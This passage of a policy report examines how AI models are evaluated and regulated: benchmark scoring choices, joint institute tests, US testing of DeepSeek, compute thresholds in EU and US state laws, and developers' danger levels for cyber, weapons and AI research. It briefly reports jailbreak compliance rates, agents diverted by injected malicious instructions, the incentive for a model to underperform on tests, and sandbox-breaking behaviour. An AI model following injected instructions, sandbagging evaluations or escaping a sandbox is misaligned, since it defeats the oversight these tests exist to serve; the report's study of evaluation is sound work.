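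These two cases support the network's decision to let the settings for producing answers vary. But identical scoring can also mislead. One CTI-Bench task leaves unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, got both right and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions would give it 0.2%, also a poor estimate of its knowledge, since it scored 70.9% under Berriche and colleagues' standardized procedure.

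These are extreme cases, and a tester who read a sample of the answers would notice most of them. Many effects were much smaller. For example, different ways of extracting an answer from the same output changed scores by up to 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3. Even so, when Berriche and colleagues standardized the procedures, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Their own procedure also involved debatable choices, so the new rankings aren't necessarily correct.

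### Taking part and having authority

If so much depends on the procedure, it matters who writes it and who runs the test. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in each of the three exercises, 29 roles in all. They distinguish design authority (deciding on the harms, tasks, metrics and scoring) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing power, model access and other resources a test needs).

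| Institute | Exercises with a documented role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are minimums because seven of the 29 roles are blank and an institute may have done work that nobody recorded. The roles are blank because the report on the first exercise names only its leaders.

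In the second exercise, Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili results. In the third, it also wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, only Kenya has no record of running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test doesn't give an institute the authority or the means to repeat it on its own terms.

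Poverty can't fully explain why there is no record of Kenya running a model, since there is none for Canada either. The documents don't show whether the two countries wanted to run one. An institute with a small staff might reasonably prefer to contribute its knowledge of a language and leave the computing to Singapore.

Adan and colleagues observe that the automated judges did worst in the languages of the participants who had the least control over the judges. The evidence for this is mixed. Kiswahili fits the pattern, but Hindi fits less well, because Singapore analysed the Hindi results in the third exercise. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leaders. A shortage of training data in some languages may explain more of the errors than the division of authority.

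An institute can also influence other people's tests for years without joining them, by writing the software or reference documents they use. The US institute did not take part in the third exercise, but the testers used its version of Cybench, and the network later based its guidance on NIST AI 800-2.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one category of harm, including its metrics and scoring, and have direct access to the models. Having a single institute run every test would avoid the differences between harnesses that have caused many problems elsewhere, but it would not show whether another institute would get the same result. Japan and Australia ran independent tests in the second exercise, and three institutes ran the hacking tests in the third. These repeated tests are better evidence of a shared procedure than a report published jointly by many countries.

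### Testing a rival's models

China isn't a member of the network. The US institute, which had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Chinese models on its own in September 2025. It compared three models from the company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation.

CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. CAISI's tests also covered ability, cost and how often a model repeated what CAISI considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented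 the results as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called the evaluation a political hit piece in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that it contained no evidence of spyware or hidden back doors. This objection is a fair answer to some of the alarm around DeepSeek, but it doesn't refute CAISI's figures, because a model can be easy to jailbreak without containing either. Lutnick's comments are a reason to check the choice of tests and comparison models carefully, but they don't show that CAISI made any measurement errors.

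DeepSeek had published its own safety results in *Nature* the same month. It rated its R1 model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said the risk control system in its own service made the model safer. Both accounts could be accurate, because CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with newer American ones, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the risk control system.

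China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in early 2025. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and a government think tank rather than running one central institute. One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, published tests of Chinese and American models in July 2025. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines" for intolerable risk, although most had reached its warning level for persuasion and manipulation.

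Because DeepSeek releases its models' weights, American and Chinese testers could fairly easily check each other's results on them. A laboratory in Shanghai could run CAISI's tests on the same model without asking anyone for access. But CAISI built some of its benchmarks privately, and a rival could repeat those tests only if CAISI shared the prompts and scoring rules.

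## Training compute as the measure in law

The European Union and three American states have built their AI rules around training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. They did so because, although anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and test the model, the rules must also cover models that outsiders can't access and models that companies haven't finished training. President Biden also used training compute in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

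In its 2025 draft guidelines, the EU's AI Office called benchmarks "too immature" to provide reliable criteria for classifying general-purpose models, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Unlike a benchmark score, a count of training operations doesn't depend on a harness, a prompt or a number of attempts. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, and the EU's AI Act relies on this by requiring a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold.

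California wrote similar reasons into its law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third, because companies rarely publish how much they used and outsiders have to estimate it.

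### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways, which the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes as tracking the use of the chips or working from the model's architecture. For most language models, the second method comes down to a rule of thumb:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

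Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That exceeds the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ but is well below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens. In a smaller example from the Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² operations.

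Training compute can also be checked against the chips used. Suppose the developer of the larger model used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and kept them 40% busy. Training would take about 52 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days, but could only guess that the chips were 30% to 50% busy, would estimate between 1.35 × 10²⁵ and 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations. That range is narrow enough to place the model on the correct side of both thresholds, but an equally rough estimate for a model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ couldn't show whether it was below the higher one.

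When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

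Lawmakers also have to decide which operations to count. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). The three state laws include the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but don't mention synthetic data. If a developer spent 9 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating data for it, the total under the EU's method would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. Under the states' wording, the developer could argue that the total was only 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the states' threshold.

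### Five rules compared

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | Over 10²³ floating-point operations for a general-purpose model; over 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk | The model generates text, audio, images or video (for the 10²³ test); no revenue test | Documentation and copyright duties; above 10²⁵, also model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
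| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Published safety framework and risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
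| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same revenue test; exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state | Similar duties, a disclosure statement every two years and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same revenue test | Similar duties, a yearly disclosure statement, an annual outside audit and incident reports within 72 hours |

The Commission uses 10²³, the lower of the two European thresholds, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, having raised it from a proposed 10²² after public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A provider can still point to other facts. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, as Freshfields'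 *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold, in the article reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", though companies may contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, but the Commission must change it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

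The American states reached a common definition only after changing the conditions other than compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of *SB 1047*. Its successor, SB 53, replaced the training cost with the developer's revenue. According to the committee's analysis of *SB 53*, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections, stopped covering models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

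New York's original bill also had a $100 million cost test, but the final version replaced it with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt this approach, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file disclosure statements from 2027 and publish safety frameworks from 2028.

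California's definition may change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on it until June 2026, and the department's first recommendations to the legislature are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend a new threshold. If the legislature adopted one and the other two states didn't, the three states would no longer share a definition.

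### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's test has no revenue condition, so a small company with a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the same basic duties as Google. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission expected only a handful of companies to have such models but accepted that this could change.

The state laws define two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates. It must also publish its safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

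The main penalty clauses in the California and New York laws follow the same division, applying only to large frontier developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version of the Illinois bill that the state senate passed has New York's amounts and the same restriction. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore have duties in California, but the state could not use the main penalty clause to fine the company for ignoring them.

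Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already have accountants and tax returns, but it is a poor guide to danger. The revenue condition makes more sense as a way to spare small firms the cost of paperwork, which is how SB 53's findings describe it. The findings also state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

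Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It also claims that no existing model meets the law's 10²⁶ threshold, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. This is hard to accept, because Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 both passed 10²⁶, and by February 2025 it had already identified several models above 10²⁵, only one order of magnitude lower. If Brookings were right, the law would cover only companies that had started training a model above the threshold.

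The disagreement shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify training compute. Epoch's estimates rest on what companies have disclosed about their chips and training, and xAI could easily confirm or correct them. Nobody can check Brookings' claim or Epoch's by running the model, the way they could check a benchmark score.

Companies that modify someone else's model are harder to classify. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most businesses would use to adapt a model.

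California has no such rule. Lawfare points out that SB 53 doesn't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must add the original developer's compute to its own. If it must, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by adapting the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. If not, application developers could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting the cumulative compute but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. The Airbnb example works only if the cumulative total exceeds 10²⁶, so it doesn't describe every company that uses an open model now and is more a warning about future models.

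### What the count misses

Training compute measures an input, and models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the EU's compute threshold. The compute a model uses after training, when it works on a user's request, also undermines it.

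As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models to fall below it. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model would be as capable as one the EU presumes to carry systemic risk, but would fall below the threshold.

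Larger budgets have the opposite effect, because a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Epoch has also estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. At that rate, frontier models soon become ordinary. Raising the threshold would exempt companies that have fallen behind, but their models may be just as dangerous as before. The right change depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models or all models above some absolute level of danger. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and SB 53 is also aimed at the frontier, so raising the threshold would fit both laws.

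Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose a company distills the 200-billion-parameter model into one with 8 billion parameters, using 2 trillion tokens. The small model's own training takes 9.6 × 10²² operations, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. The Commission closed part of this gap. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the original model's compute counts as well, so a developer can't avoid the rules by releasing only compressed versions. This is easy to apply when one company owns both models, but a rival that trains on the answers of another company's model may not know how much compute the original took.

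Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens what worked, can improve a model's reasoning without the expense of a larger pre-training run. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-5. It was generally stronger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but in September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute. Epoch thought this was because OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller base model, and expected OpenAI to increase total training compute again with GPT-6.

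This is an estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published either figure. If it is right, ranking the two models by compute puts them in the wrong order. A threshold could still be useful, because both models could be above it. But the states' rules apply to each frontier model separately. If GPT-5 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would not have had to publish SB 53's risk summaries for it, even if the weaker GPT-4.5 had exceeded the threshold.

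None of the five counts includes the compute a model uses to answer. The 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as much compute as 1,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness at maximum effort than without reasoning, although its training compute was the same in both tests. A developer or customer can change the effort setting after the regulator has classified the model.

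### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept many of these limitations in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They defend compute as an initial filter that regulators can use to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but argue that it shouldn't determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable approach for now.

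The defence of compute as a first filter is persuasive where a mistake at that stage does little harm and officials can correct it later. The easiest mistake to correct is covering a model needlessly, since its developer only has to run some tests and write a report. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so regulators need a way to cover models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds. It could designate DeepSeek-V3 if the model's capabilities or impact justified it, even though the model's 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations fall below the threshold.

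The defence applies less well to the state laws. They define a frontier model by compute alone, and California's lawmakers removed both the coverage of models below the threshold and the Attorney General's power to change it. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, stays outside SB 53 until the legislature changes the law. In return, developers get more certainty, because no official can decide after release that a model below the threshold was covered all along.

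A filter based on test scores might identify dangerous models more accurately than a compute threshold, but someone would have to test every model to decide which ones needed testing. Developers would also have a reason to make their models underperform on the chosen test. A company could avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just below it, but it would have to give up further training, whereas it could make a capable model underperform on a test with very little loss of capability.

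### The EU's conditions for model evaluations

Once a model passes the 10²⁵ threshold, its developer must also produce test results. The AI Act requires model evaluations, including adversarial testing, that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it names no protocol or benchmark. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

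Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They choose suitable methods for each risk. Examples in the code include question sets, benchmarks, attempts by testers to break the safeguards, and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Developers may also run lighter tests at intervals during development, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain amount.

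The code requires developers to use scientifically sound methods in these evaluations. The results must be informative about the model's behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them under the same conditions. Testers must also have enough time, computing power and access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where appropriate.

The code has separate requirements for elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities. Developers have to use up-to-date methods, match what a realistic attacker could do with the model, and reduce the chance that the model hides what it can do. If the invented programming test were meant to find out how dangerous the model could be, the developer's harness and higher reasoning effort would fit the code better than the evaluator's plain settings, even though those settings were fairer for comparing models.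 A second attempt might also be justified, because a hacker can usually try again. Leaving out ten tasks because their environments crashed would still need an explanation.

These conditions allow new tests to replace old ones that saturate, whereas a law that named SWE-bench Verified would have needed an amendment. They also allow two developers to comply without producing any comparable scores. One might test hacking with Cybench and the other with a private network built by its own staff. The AI Office would have to judge whether each test was rigorous, how well each company had elicited its model's abilities, and whether the results justified the company's conclusion about the risk. It can check the 10²⁵ threshold with a formula, but it needs experts to make these judgements, and companies can dispute them.

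Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the relevant article, which lets developers rely on an approved code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The Commission focuses its enforcement for these developers on whether they follow the code. A developer that has a model above the compute threshold and follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

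## Danger levels in developers' own safety frameworks

The three American state laws make large frontier developers publish a safety framework, but the developers still decide how much dangerous ability is too much. Anthropic started the practice in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Anthropic hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Its rivals, however, set different levels and described them in different words.

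### Three sets of thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and the table follows the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

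| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | No formal threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattacks, upper level | Critical: exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | None | None |
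| Known weapons | High: "meaningful" help to novices with known biological or chemical threats | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | CB-2: can replace world-leading specialists throughout development | No separate level |
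| Faster AI research | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a good "mid-career research engineer assistant" | AI doubles the 2018–2024 pace of progress | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |
| Automated AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Same threshold as above | Fully automates any Google AI research team at a similar cost |

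OpenAI's High level for weapons and Anthropic's CB-1 match most closely. Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources, not training, so a rich group with one chemistry graduate fits OpenAI's description but perhaps not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's free chatbots as its baseline would find that the same model adds less danger.

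The levels for novel weapons are harder to match. Suppose a model helps an experienced virologist design a new pathogen, but the virologist still has to do the hardest parts. OpenAI could call this model Critical because it enables an expert to develop a novel threat. Anthropic could leave it below CB-2 because it can't replace the virologist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* traces Anthropic's wording to version 3.3 of its policy. The earlier wording described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which fits the model in this example better. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

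Anthropic tests hacking ability thoroughly even though it has no formal threshold for it. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test, including ExploitBench. OpenAI also used ExploitBench as part of the evidence for a ruling that required stricter controls on a model's development. Anthropic also limits how much its strongest models will help with hacking. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the widely available version blocks high-risk requests and that organisations have to apply for the more permissive one. But Anthropic has not published a level of hacking ability at which it must impose these restrictions.

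Developers' danger levels for AI research differ even in their units. OpenAI illustrates its Critical level with an advance like the one from o1 to o3, made in four weeks instead of about 20. Anthropic's level, a doubling of the 2018–2024 rate of progress, would cut the same 20 weeks to ten if 2024 was a typical year of that period. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its framework, it explained that readers could take its first wording to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Researchers who write code twice as fast may not make progress twice as fast, because their experiments still have to wait for computers.

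### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

OpenAI uses automated tests as the first step in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. For each test, the company chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached it. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has reached the threshold or ask for a deeper study. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The scores alone don't settle the ruling, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear whether the group sees them all.

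On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI still paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, so "cannot rule out" worked as an unofficial level between High and Critical.

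OpenAI made the formal ruling on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In case Astra had seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

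Experts then led tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of hacking ability, but OpenAI had to decide whether Astra met either of the two conditions for Critical. The first requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the expert assessments that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, so a model that can break into both can probably break into other things, but nobody has defined how many systems count as many. OpenAI also summarised the threshold as working "without a person guiding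 each step", which is looser than "without human intervention". The second condition requires novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal, but not on many systems. Astra's browser attack might satisfy it, but OpenAI doesn't say which condition it relied on or how much direction the experts gave. A stricter reader could have asked for more evidence before moving Astra above High.

The ruling is believable partly because it was inconvenient for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The decision to release Astra is harder to assess. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard", which it had not yet written. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level,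 but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August. On 1 September OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not publish a minimum for this figure.

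### Anthropic's rulings on weapons

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same result for Claude Opus 5 in July (*System Card*, 2026), noting that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Such comparisons save work when a model is only slightly better than the last one. But a series of small improvements could together reach a threshold even if none looked large enough to change the result.

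Anthropic's next system card, for Mythos 5.2 in November, shows what kind of evidence goes into a CB-2 ruling. Each participant used the model on one of two research scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made poor judgements, for example about how new an idea was.

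Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either, after one measure had risen by almost 80% while another remained low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with this decision but calls such rulings "a function of vibes" and wants Anthropic to state what higher number would have changed its mind. That number would be hard to choose well, because saving an expert 30 days on an unworkable plan may be less dangerous than saving two days on a workable one. Anthropic could still publish the combination of time saved and feasibility that would worry it, so that outsiders could check its next ruling against that standard.

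### Rulings and measures of AI doing AI research

Judgement plays an even larger part when the question is whether AI is speeding up AI research. By early 2026, Anthropic's tests for this were too easy. According to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task where the threshold was 100-fold. The post says Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions to rule that the model was not too autonomous. Employees know the work, but their employer's release of the model depends on their answers.

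In November 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 said that the model had not met the company's AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based this conclusion on expected future models and the overall rate of progress instead of on current models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety framework.

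Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company. But this makes the threshold hard for outsiders to use. Several models, better tools and more computers may together speed up research, and testing any one model would not show their combined effect.

Mowshowitz objects to the ruling on Mythos 5.2 because it came days after METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which METR thought could be as high as threefold. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, but he considers the two models close in ability. The estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold of 2, and the upper figure is above it. Both are well below the factor of five in OpenAI's Critical level. The comparison is rough because METR and the two companies use different baseline periods, but it suggests that a laboratory could cross Anthropic's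 threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level.

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Google measures code instead, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it.

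These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. Suppose an engineer chooses an experiment, has a model write 1,000 lines of code for it, rewrites 200 of them and interprets the result. AI has written 80% of the code but has probably not led the work. Whether the model did an intern's job depends on how long a researcher would have needed to write the code. Anthropic's figures also differ widely depending on the measure. It said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May and led 26% of the work three months later.

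None of these measures shows how fast research is going, which is what the thresholds are mostly about. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI also halved the time people needed for their part, research would go 1 / 0.37, or 2.7, times as fast. The same 26% could therefore mean an acceleration well below Anthropic's threshold or well above it. Both calculations assume that the percentage refers to working time and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, slows the research.

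### The British 32-step cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute has given models from different companies the same hacking test. In the test, called "The Last Ones", an agent has to complete 32 steps to take over an entire simulated company network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Because the institute ran the test itself, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could choose the harness or the number of attempts.

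In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to say which company's model was better in April. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% with three successes in ten attempts, and about 3% to 56% with two. The result in May isn't conclusive either. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had eight successes between them, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still happen about 17% of the time. The average number of steps uses more of the information in each attempt,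 so it is probably a better basis for comparing models that rarely finish.

The range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completed the range could therefore attack a small, weakly defended network, but might fail against the hardened targets in OpenAI's Critical level.

The two companies responded differently to similar scores. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and released it widely with safeguards. The results don't show that either company was wrong, because the models differed in other ways, as did the companies' safeguards. But using the same test did not give the companies a shared rule for when to hold a model back.

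### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

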